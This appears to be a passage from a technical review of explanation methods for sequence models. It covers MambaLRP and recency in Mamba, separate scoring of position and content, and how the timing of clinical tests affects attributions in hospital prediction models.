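In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) extended layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to Mamba, including several components for which LRP had no rules. They started with the gradient multiplied by the input, which is equivalent to a basic form of LRP, and found three places where the total relevance changed.

The first was SiLU, an activation function that multiplies its input $x$ by the sigmoid of $x$. The second was the recurrence, because $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ all depend on the input. The third was the gate in each block, which multiplies the recurrence's output by another function of the same input. For example, a gate that multiplied an input of 3 by itself would output 9, but its gradient times its input would be 6 × 3 = 18, twice the output.

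Their repairs treat some quantities as constants during the backward pass. They tested each repair by leaving it out and computing a version of the degradation score, where higher is better:

| Component | Held constant in the backward pass | Score without the repair: film reviews | Score without the repair: ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | The sigmoid | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Recurrence | $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ | 0.577 | 0.144 |
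| Gate | Half of the product | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| All three repairs in place | | 1.978 | 4.715 |

The repair to the recurrence accounts for most of the gain. With all three repairs, MambaLRP scored highest in all 13 combinations of model and dataset. SmoothGrad came second for the smallest language model on film reviews, with 1.377, and a method based on hidden attention came second on ImageNet, with 2.676. MambaLRP took about 0.03 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.97 for integrated gradients. The score comparison includes a random ranking but not a fixed last-to-first ranking.

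Holding the decay constant leaves out any effect an input has through the decay. In the example with a decay of 0.1, suppose that the last input adds nothing to the state itself. MambaLRP gives the first input 0.2 and the last input 0, although the last input removed four fifths of the first one's contribution. Shapley values include that removal. If a mask token has a decay of 0.5, the output is 1 with only the first input present, 0 with only the last, and 0.2 with both, so the first input gets 0.6 and the last gets −0.4. Both explanations sum to 0.2, and both give each token a single score that mixes in its distance from the end.

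### Which positions Mamba draws on

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used their method to test how far back in the context Mamba-130M uses information. They gave it 127 question-answering texts of up to 8,192 tokens, had it generate ten more tokens for each, and recorded the positions of the ten most relevant tokens for every prediction. Most were among the last few tokens before the prediction, but some came from all over the context. In one text of 5,775 tokens, the model completed a release date as 1972, and dates far back in the text ranked among the most relevant tokens.

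A count of top-ten tokens shows that distant tokens can rank highly, but not what share of the relevance they receive. It also can't separate position from content, since recent words are often the most informative for predicting the next one.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, measured influence directly, as the size of the gradient of an output with respect to an earlier input. They prove that in a single layer this influence has an upper bound that shrinks exponentially with distance, even when the decay depends on the input. How quickly this bound shrinks depends on the largest decay factor. If that factor is 0.999, the product of decays could still be 37 per cent after 1,000 steps. Their measurements are more informative than the bound. In Mamba models of several sizes, the logarithm of the influence fell roughly linearly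 with distance both before and during training, so the preference for recent inputs that exists before training can't have come from the data.

They also trained several models to classify small images fed in as sequences of 1,024 pixels, then added noise to the last or first 32:

| Model | Accuracy, no noise | Noise in last 32 | Noise in first 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.674 | 0.126 | 0.658 |
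| H3 | 0.654 | 0.569 | 0.654 |
| RWKV | 0.474 | 0.150 | 0.466 |
| Transformer | 0.580 | 0.535 | 0.447 |

With ten classes, Mamba's accuracy of 0.126 is close to chance. Wang and colleagues attribute this to recency, but the drop is surprisingly large for the loss of one of an image's 32 rows. The noise may also have caused large step sizes, which would erase what the state held about the other 31 rows. H3, an earlier state-space model whose decay doesn't depend on the input, lost much less accuracy. But input-dependent decay can't be the whole explanation, because RWKV's accuracy also collapsed, and its decay was fixed in the version Wang and colleagues cite.

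A later experiment gives stronger evidence linking the recency to the decay. Wang and colleagues fixed one coordinate of the state at a decay of 1, so that it never fades, and another at a decay of 0. This raised accuracy from 34 to 82 per cent in four-layer models that had to recall a value from 256 stored pairs.

This is consistent with the relevant dates that MambaLRP identified thousands of tokens back, because average influence can fall steeply with distance while the model keeps a few items by assigning small step sizes to what follows them. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) notes that earlier studies established when Mamba forgets but not what it forgets. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) examines both recency and primacy, an advantage for the earliest elements.

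If the influence of earlier tokens fades in the model itself, an explainer that gives late tokens higher scores may be correct. The same may have been true of BERT and the shuffled punctuation.

### Scoring the decay separately

*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, comes closest to separating position from content. Its method explains VMamba, an image classifier that reads each picture in four different orders. The method compares the real image with a reference image and divides the change in output among selection (the effects of $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$), content carried by the hidden state, and content that bypasses the state.

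When the model multiplies two quantities, such as a decay and a state, MambaLIFT assigns each its own effect plus half of their interaction. In the running example, the state before the last step is 2. With a reference state of 0 and a reference decay of 0.5, the state's share is 0.5 × 2 − 0.4 = 0.6 and the decay's share is −0.4. These are the same Shapley values as before, but MambaLIFT also identifies the −0.4 as an effect of selection.

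That still doesn't measure the effect of position. If the decay is 0.5 at every step in both the real input and the reference, selection gets 0 and the first input gets 1. Distance has reduced the first input's contribution from 8 to 1, but this reduction gets no score because the reference has the same decay. Kakati and Puhan also separate relevance the model reads out immediately from relevance it reads out at least one step later. This shows whether the state's memory matters, but doesn't distinguish one step back from a thousand.

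On 1,000 held-out images, MambaLIFT did better than MambaLRP in a removal test that replaced pixels with the average colour, but the advantage was no longer clear when the test used blurred pixels instead. Kakati and Puhan caution that their shares account for the output but don't predict the effect of altering a mechanism. They also deliberately inserted four errors into their code, and one of them, a wrong derivative, left the relevance total intact, so a method that conserves relevance can still contain an error.

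### What carries over from transformers

Methods that reorder the input need only the model's outputs, so OrdShap works on Mamba without modification. PoSHAP should carry over too, since Dickinson and Meyer developed it on recurrent networks. The decay example shows what OrdShap would return. Take an input of 8, an eraser that adds nothing and sets its decay to 0.1, and a filler that adds nothing and has the same decay as the mask, 0.5. Averaging over all six orders gives:

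| | First place | Second place | Third place | Value importance | Position importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input of 8 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 8 | 4.13 | +3.4 |
| Eraser | 0 | −0.4 | −1.2 | −0.53 | −0.6 |
| Filler | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method detects the eraser, which MambaLRP scored at 0, and shows that it erases more when it comes later. But the scores for the input of 8 also depend on the other inputs in the sequence. If a second filler replaced the eraser, the 8 would have a value importance of 4.67 and a position importance of 3. The hats and the bag depended on each other in the same way. This dependence is normal in Mamba, because every element sets a decay for everything before it.

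For the same reason, masking in Mamba can change distances even though it leaves every element in place. Masking the last input in the running example restores a decay of 0.5 and raises the first input's contribution from 0.2 to 1. Deleting an element removes its decay, so all earlier elements contribute more.

Mamba's recurrence uses no positional encoding, so PA-LRP has no positional encoding to score. If a designer adds a learned positional vector to the input, the rule for sums can score that vector, but not the order information carried by the recurrence.

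MambaLRP holds each decay factor constant, which keeps the explainer from adding a recency bias of its own but leaves the decay without a score. Under AttnLRP's equal split for products, each decay factor would instead take half of the relevance passing back through the state at every step. An input ten steps back would then keep less than a thousandth of that relevance, even if the model had forgotten nothing.

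A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no controlled comparison of position effects in attributions for Mamba and transformers. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared Mamba-130M with two Llama models and found that Llama-3 drew more on the middle of the context, while both it and Mamba favoured recent tokens. But the Llama models have 7 and 8 billion parameters, were trained differently from Mamba, and were scored with a different version of LRP. Ali and colleagues used models of similar size trained on the same text, but they consider it meaningless to compare scores from explainers designed for different architectures. Wang and colleagues' image experiment tests both architectures on one task, but it measures accuracy, not attributions.

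The three-sentence test by Kamp and colleagues, with only one causal sentence in each causal input, would be a good starting point. A researcher could train a transformer and a Mamba model of equal size on it, check their accuracy at each position, and explain both with the same masking method.

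## Timing and measured values in clinical records

The staff who make the entries in a hospital record also decide when to make them. They order many medical tests because they are worried about a patient, so the time of a test can carry information that its result doesn't. A researcher therefore can't choose where the causal entry goes, as they can with the causal sentence in a three-sentence test they build themselves.

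### What the hour of a test predicts

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how much information the timing of laboratory tests carries. They took the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals, randomly picked one test per patient for each of 272 types of laboratory test, and tried to predict whether the patient would be alive three years later.

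Their main example is the white-cell count, which can point to infection, among other things. Patients with a normal count had a survival rate of 94.3 per cent, compared with 86.7 per cent for a low count and 87.9 per cent for a high one. Timing could cancel or reverse that difference:

| Normal count | Survived | Abnormal count | Survived, low count | Survived, high count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
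| At 4 am | 85.4% | At 4 pm | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| On a Sunday | 87.8% | On a Wednesday | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Less than a day after the last count | 78.9% | At least a year after the last count | 97.4% | 95.3% |

Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night and rarely repeat a count within a day unless they think the patient is ill.

For each type of test, Agniel et al. (2018) fitted models that predicted survival from age, sex and race, plus either the results or the timing of two consecutive tests. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the gap between the tests. It predicted survival better than the results did for 118 of 174 types of test, or 68 per cent. The 174 exclude 36 types for which neither helped, so timing was the better predictor for 56 per cent of all 210.

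The gap accounts for much of this. It was the best single predictor in 76 of the 210 tests, ahead of the result's value in 56 and the hour in 47. When the models used only one test, and so had no gap, the hour was the best predictor in 104 of 248 tests and the value in 106. But for readmission within 30 days, the hour was the best single predictor in 46 of 107 tests and the gap in only 11.

Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models simple, using one type of test at a time. A model that also used the patient's diagnoses and drugs might gain less from timing. The records date from 2001 to 2006, and other hospitals have different routines. Some laboratory values also follow a daily rhythm, so the hour of a test can reflect the patient's body as well as the care given.

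The 4 am result may instead be due to hospital schedules, not a doctor's worry. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* (2024) notes that hospitals routinely draw blood in the early morning so that results are ready for ward rounds. A 4 am test may therefore show mainly that the patient was in hospital. Agniel and colleagues found that the clinical setting explained some of the link between hour and survival, but not all of it. In intensive-care data, where every patient is in hospital, an early-morning test may provide little information, and a test at an unusual hour may provide more.

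The hour and the gap are timing, not position, so a model that receives only the order of the entries can't use them directly. But position can carry some of the same information. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services. Patients in class 4 of the scale that anaesthetists use to grade health had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as those in class 1, the healthiest. If sicker patients have longer records, the presence of a hundredth entry is a sign of illness regardless of what that entry contains.

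A high importance for timing can correctly describe the model and still reveal little about the patient's body, because the timing may reflect the suspicion that led someone to order the test. Such a prediction is also fragile. If a hospital began testing every patient at 4 am, the model's risk estimates could rise even though the patients were no sicker.

### Presence, time and result

A laboratory test can affect a model's prediction through its presence in the record, its timing, or its result. Suppose a model predicts a 10 per cent risk of death for a patient with no white-cell count on record. Adding an average count taken at 4 pm raises the predicted risk to 12 per cent. Changing the time to 4 am raises it to 25 per cent, and replacing the average count with the patient's own, reassuring count lowers it to 22 per cent. The test's presence therefore adds 2 percentage points, its timing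 adds 13, and its result subtracts 3.

An explainer that removes the whole entry returns a single score of +12 points. A doctor who sees this score next to a normal count could conclude that the model treats normal counts as dangerous. If the explainer replaces only the result with the average, it returns −3 points, which leaves out the effect of the hour. The three parts may also interact, so changing them in a different order could give them different shares.

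The hospital records that Hill and colleagues used contained no numerical results to score, so their value importance described whether an item was present. Anyone who reports a score for "content" in clinical data needs to specify whether it reflects the presence of a test, its result, or both.

### "What" and "when" scores for sepsis

Two papers on predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, propose separate scores for position and content. *Explaining Temporal Effects in Sepsis Prediction*, from a NeurIPS 2025 workshop on generative AI for health, introduces Positional Explanation, which divides an attribution between a feature's content and its position. The paper applies the method to GPT-2 and Mamba models fine-tuned on two patient datasets, PhysioNet and MC-MED. According to its abstract, the method gets higher faithfulness scores than existing methods and reveals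 temporal patterns they miss.

*Interpreting Sepsis Prediction through Positional Explanation*, listed for ICML 2026, describes a similar method, PaX, which gives each measurement a "what" score for the feature and a "when" score for its temporal position. The paper uses the same two data sources and adds a third model, MedGemma. It claims that PaX reveals secondary early-warning signs, agrees better with clinical expertise, and exposes positional biases that ordinary attributions hide.

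Neither abstract contains a formula or a numerical result that we could use to check these claims, but the choice of models narrows down how PaX could work. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position, MedGemma comes from a family that uses rotary encoding, and Mamba's recurrence uses no positional encoding. A "when" score that means the same thing in all three therefore can't come from the positional encodings alone. PaX could reorder the input, as OrdShap does, but then it would rely on records that no hospital would produce. It could also change the time stamps, if the models receive them.

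Both abstracts use terms for timing and position interchangeably, and neither makes clear whether "when" means clock time or position in the sequence. A doctor who wants to know how early a warning sign appeared needs clock time.

Agreement with clinical expertise is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, as in OrdShap's glucose example, because the model may rely on the hours when staff order tests rather than on a physiological sign. The claim about positional biases is also uncertain, because a bias in the scores could come from the model or from PaX. Kamp and colleagues had the same problem with shuffled punctuation.

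### Maps that change within five minutes

Many hospital models update their prediction throughout a patient's stay. In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) ran 14 interpretability methods on one such model, which predicts whether a patient's circulation will fail within 12 hours. Its input is a grid of 465,696 cells, covering 231 variables recorded every five minutes for a week. Each of the 2,016 predictions has a separate score for every cell, so a full explanation for one patient would contain about 939 million scores for each outcome.

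For two patients, the gradient, occlusion and ablation methods each gave noticeably different attribution maps for predictions five minutes apart, although a patient's condition should hardly change in that time. Gradient methods also put most of the importance on the current step and almost none on the earlier hours.

Whether this is a failure depends on the model. An attribution describes the model's computation, so if the model relies on the newest reading, the bright column in its map should move forward one step with each new reading. Aligning the maps by time before the prediction, so that "five minutes ago" is in the same column in each, would show how much of the change is only this shift.

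Yadav and Subbian also took their maps from moments when both patients were already in circulatory failure. The task requires predictions only for patients who are not, so the model may never have been trained on what to output at those moments. The definition of failure also includes patients with raised lactate who are receiving any drug that acts on the blood vessels, so the model partly learns to predict a treatment decision.

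Their finding about later observations is firmer. The model's causal mask stops a prediction from using any later reading, so the correct score for such a reading is exactly zero. Yet later readings influenced the scores from occlusion, ablation and permutation, so the fault must lie with the explainer or its software. In some cases, an occlusion window might be responsible. If it hides steps 198 to 202 together, all five share the resulting change in the prediction at step 200, although the last two could not have contributed. Any analyst with a causal model can check whether later readings score zero, without needing artificial data.

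Yadav and Subbian prefer methods that learn a mask over the whole record, such as Dynamask and ExtremalMask. These methods produced smoother maps, with scores that rose towards the onset of failure. But Dynamask's training objective rewards smoothness, so a smooth map doesn't show that the model behaves smoothly, and the map could hide a real dependence on one sudden reading. Yadav and Subbian also compared the maps by eye, for two patients, and without a removal test. They present the maps as a tool for developers, not for decisions at the bedside.

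### Explaining only the newest readings

A risk of 40 per cent means one thing for a patient who was at 70 per cent earlier and another for a patient who was at 10. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaSHAP*, therefore explain the change in a prediction and score only the variables that staff have just measured. If $X_{T-W+1:T}$ is the latest window of $W$ time steps, they divide up

$$\Delta=f(X_{T-W+1:T})-f(X_{T-W+1:T}\setminus X_T),$$

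where the second term treats the readings at the newest step, $X_T$, as unobserved. For the recurrent network in their tests, this means carrying forward each variable's last known value.

Suppose the risk is 10 per cent with old values carried forward, 25 per cent with only the new lactate reading, 15 per cent with only the new blood pressure, and 40 per cent with both. The Shapley values are 20 points for lactate and 10 for blood pressure, which add up to the 30-point rise. DeltaSHAP estimates these values from 25 random orders of the variables. Their signs show whether each new reading raised or lowered the risk, which WinIT's scores don't show.

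The formula's second term includes the newest time step, filled with old values, so the formula does not exactly compare consecutive predictions. If the screen showed 12 per cent an hour ago, the doctor saw a rise of 28 points, but the scores add up to 30. The difference of −2 points comes from the passage of an hour, including the loss of the oldest reading from the window, and the formula assigns it to no variable. The same would happen to an effect that takes two hours to appear, because the reading that caused it would no longer be new.

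Carrying values forward also removes the information in the decision to test. If staff repeat a white-cell count within a day and get the same result, the carried value equals the new one, so the new reading scores 0. That score is correct if the network receives only the values. If it also receives an indicator of which variables staff measured, the score depends on whether the analyst switches off the indicator along with the reading.

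On a MIMIC-III task, DeltaSHAP scored 22.59 on the main removal measure and the next-best method scored 13.95. The headline improvement of 62 per cent comes from this comparison. On PhysioNet data, the scores were 3.68 and 3.27, a gain of 13 per cent. When Kim and colleagues instead measured the loss of AUC on MIMIC-III, three older methods did slightly better than DeltaSHAP.

The test also favors DeltaSHAP because both remove readings by carrying old values forward. This changes nothing for a variable that staff did not measure at the last step. Other explainers can rank such variables highly, because the model may rely on their carried values, but removing them this way does not improve those explainers' scores.

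### Cost and reliability

An explainer for a hospital has to be fast as well as faithful. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared six methods on MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. They trained three models (a recurrent network, a transformer and a hybrid) on three tasks, and explained about 1,000 samples for each model-task pair.

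Integrated gradients beat a random ranking in all nine pairs. A method by Chefer and colleagues, which weights attention maps by their gradients, works only on the models with attention. On those models, it beat integrated gradients in four of six pairs and ran about 15 times faster. DeepLIFT and LIME each did worse than the random ranking in three of nine pairs, so an analyst who used only one of them could have gotten explanations worse than chance.

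Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 samples of the mortality task would take 300 hours with KernelSHAP and 64 hours with LIME, and they call both infeasible. KernelSHAP would take about eight seconds per sample, which is slow for a study of a whole population but acceptable for a doctor asking about one patient. Scoring position separately takes even longer. OrdShap's faster version took about 40 times as long as KernelSHAP on Hill and colleagues' MIMIC-III records. At that ratio, the mortality task would take about 12,000 hours, or 500 days.

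The ranking of methods comes from removal tests, which have the weaknesses already described. It also doesn't measure how well any method handles time. The input included the intervals between events as well as the measurements, but Fan and colleagues did not report whether the explainers assigned importance to the right one.

### Separate inputs for variable, value and time

How a model encodes an event affects what an analyst can separate later. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* treats each event as a variable, a value and a time stamp, and tests models that combine these in different ways. One of them, STraTS, passes the raw value and time stamp through small learned networks and produces one token per event.

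With such a model, an analyst can change one number and keep the others. In the earlier example of patients A and B, the second glucose test was fourth in both records but came at 11:00 in one and 19:00 in the other. The analyst could rerun the model with only that test's time stamp changed to measure the effect of timing, or with only its glucose value changed to measure the effect of the result. EHRMamba, which the paper describes but does not test, inserts separate tokens for the intervals between events, so an ordinary explainer can give an interval its own score.

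The paper's own method takes a different route. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild another model's internal representation from a small number of reusable patterns. This one learns 1,280 patterns, each with a set of weights for the variables involved and up to four time windows of the form

$$g(t)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(t-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

A window centred at hour 12 ($\mu$) with a width of 3 hours ($\sigma$) gives hour 12 a weight of 1, hour 15 a weight of 0.61 and hour 18 a weight of 0.14. A second network then selects the windows that matter most to a given patient's prediction. The doctor sees something like a group of kidney measurements between hours 9 and 15, instead of a grid of cells.

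The window shows when a pattern occurred, but not whether its timing affected the model's output. The method computes each window's centre from the patient's own activations, so if the pattern comes later in another patient, the window does too. The method would still produce windows for a model that responded to the same kidney measurements in the same way at any hour.

The method had the highest faithfulness score on four of five models, across tasks from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. In the main version of the faithfulness test, the researchers replaced an event's value with the patient's nearest other value for the same variable. This doesn't change the event's presence or time, so an event that mattered only because staff had ordered it would seem unimportant. The researchers also ran a version that deletes the event. Comparing the two versions on the same events would roughly measure how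 much the model relies on a test having been done, although deletion can also affect how the model processes the remaining events.

Another test checks whether the highest-scoring cells match severe readings on a standard scale of organ failure. An explainer would score lower on this test for correctly showing that a model relied on a normal white-cell count at 4 am. The same caution applies to the ratings from four clinicians, who found the patterns plausible and gave average ratings between 4.07 and 4.40.

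### Explanations in two published models

Clinical studies mostly use simpler explanations. *Real-time dual prediction of intradialytic hypotension and hypertension* (Yun, Yang and colleagues, 2023) predicts dangerous changes in blood pressure during dialysis, using data from 302,774 sessions at a hospital in Seoul. Its network produces one set of attention weights for variables and another for time steps. Among the variables that change during a session, systolic blood pressure ranked highest, and elapsed time was also near the top.

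Elapsed time is a separate input, so it gets its own weight, which most explanations don't provide. The reason for that weight is less clear. Low blood pressure became more common after nearly four hours of dialysis, so the network may have learned something about the treatment's effect on the body. But staff took readings hourly when a patient was stable and more often when a patient was not, so the time between readings also reflects how concerned they were.

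In one session that Yun and colleagues show, the first time step had a high weight. Two of the three outcomes are defined as a rise or fall from the initial blood pressure, so the network needs the first reading as a baseline. A reader could mistake the high weight for a general preference for early readings.

Yun and colleagues also carried old readings forward to fill gaps, a common practice that complicates any score for time. If staff measure a value at 08:00 and the data repeats it every hour until 14:00, a network can use the latest copy. The explanation would then attribute a six-hour-old measurement to the 14:00 step.

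Millarch, Kaafarani and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Prediction of Day Mortality in Patients With Trauma*, trained a transformer on 7,667 Danish trauma cases to predict death within 30 days of an injury, and tested it on 1,829 later cases. The model updates its prediction from the ambulance onwards, and reached an AUROC of 0.905 one hour after first contact. They filled in missing values with zeros and added an input marking which values staff had measured. They explained the predictions with a gradient-based approximation to Shapley values.

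Records differ in length, so the researchers padded the shorter ones with empty steps, then set the attribution scores at those steps to zero. This prevents a patient's outcome from being attributed to steps that aren't in the record. But the network's attention layers already ignore padding, so those scores should have been near zero. If they weren't, zeroing them would hide a fault, and the remaining scores would no longer add up to the change in the prediction. It would be safer to report the total of the scores at the padded steps before zeroing them.

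For each variable, Millarch and colleagues averaged the absolute values of its scores over the time steps when it was measured. This makes a rare blood test comparable with a continuous heart-rate reading, but it removes the effect of how often staff measured each one. A variable with 40 readings that score 0.01 each contributes 0.40 in total, and one with 4 readings that score 0.03 each contributes 0.12, but the second ranks higher by average. Taking absolute values also discards the sign, so the charts can't show whether a drug raised or lowered the predicted risk.

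The researchers cut each record off at successive times and explained the network's prediction at each one. Lactate was most important between 6 and 24 hours, but those hours refer to when the network made the prediction, not when staff took the sample. The group of patients still in hospital also changed over time, so a shift in importance may reflect which patients remained.

At 12 hours, opioids and infusion fluids had average scores of 0.056 and 0.054, about twice the 0.029 for the Glasgow Coma Score, which measures consciousness. Millarch and colleagues say that they included treatments deliberately, because aggressive treatment is a sign of severe injury, and that they can't separate this signal from the effects of the drugs with their data. The scores show that the network's output depends heavily on what staff have given the patient. They are not a reason to withhold an opioid, and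 a risk estimate that rises after a surgeon orders fluids may add little to what the surgeon already knew.
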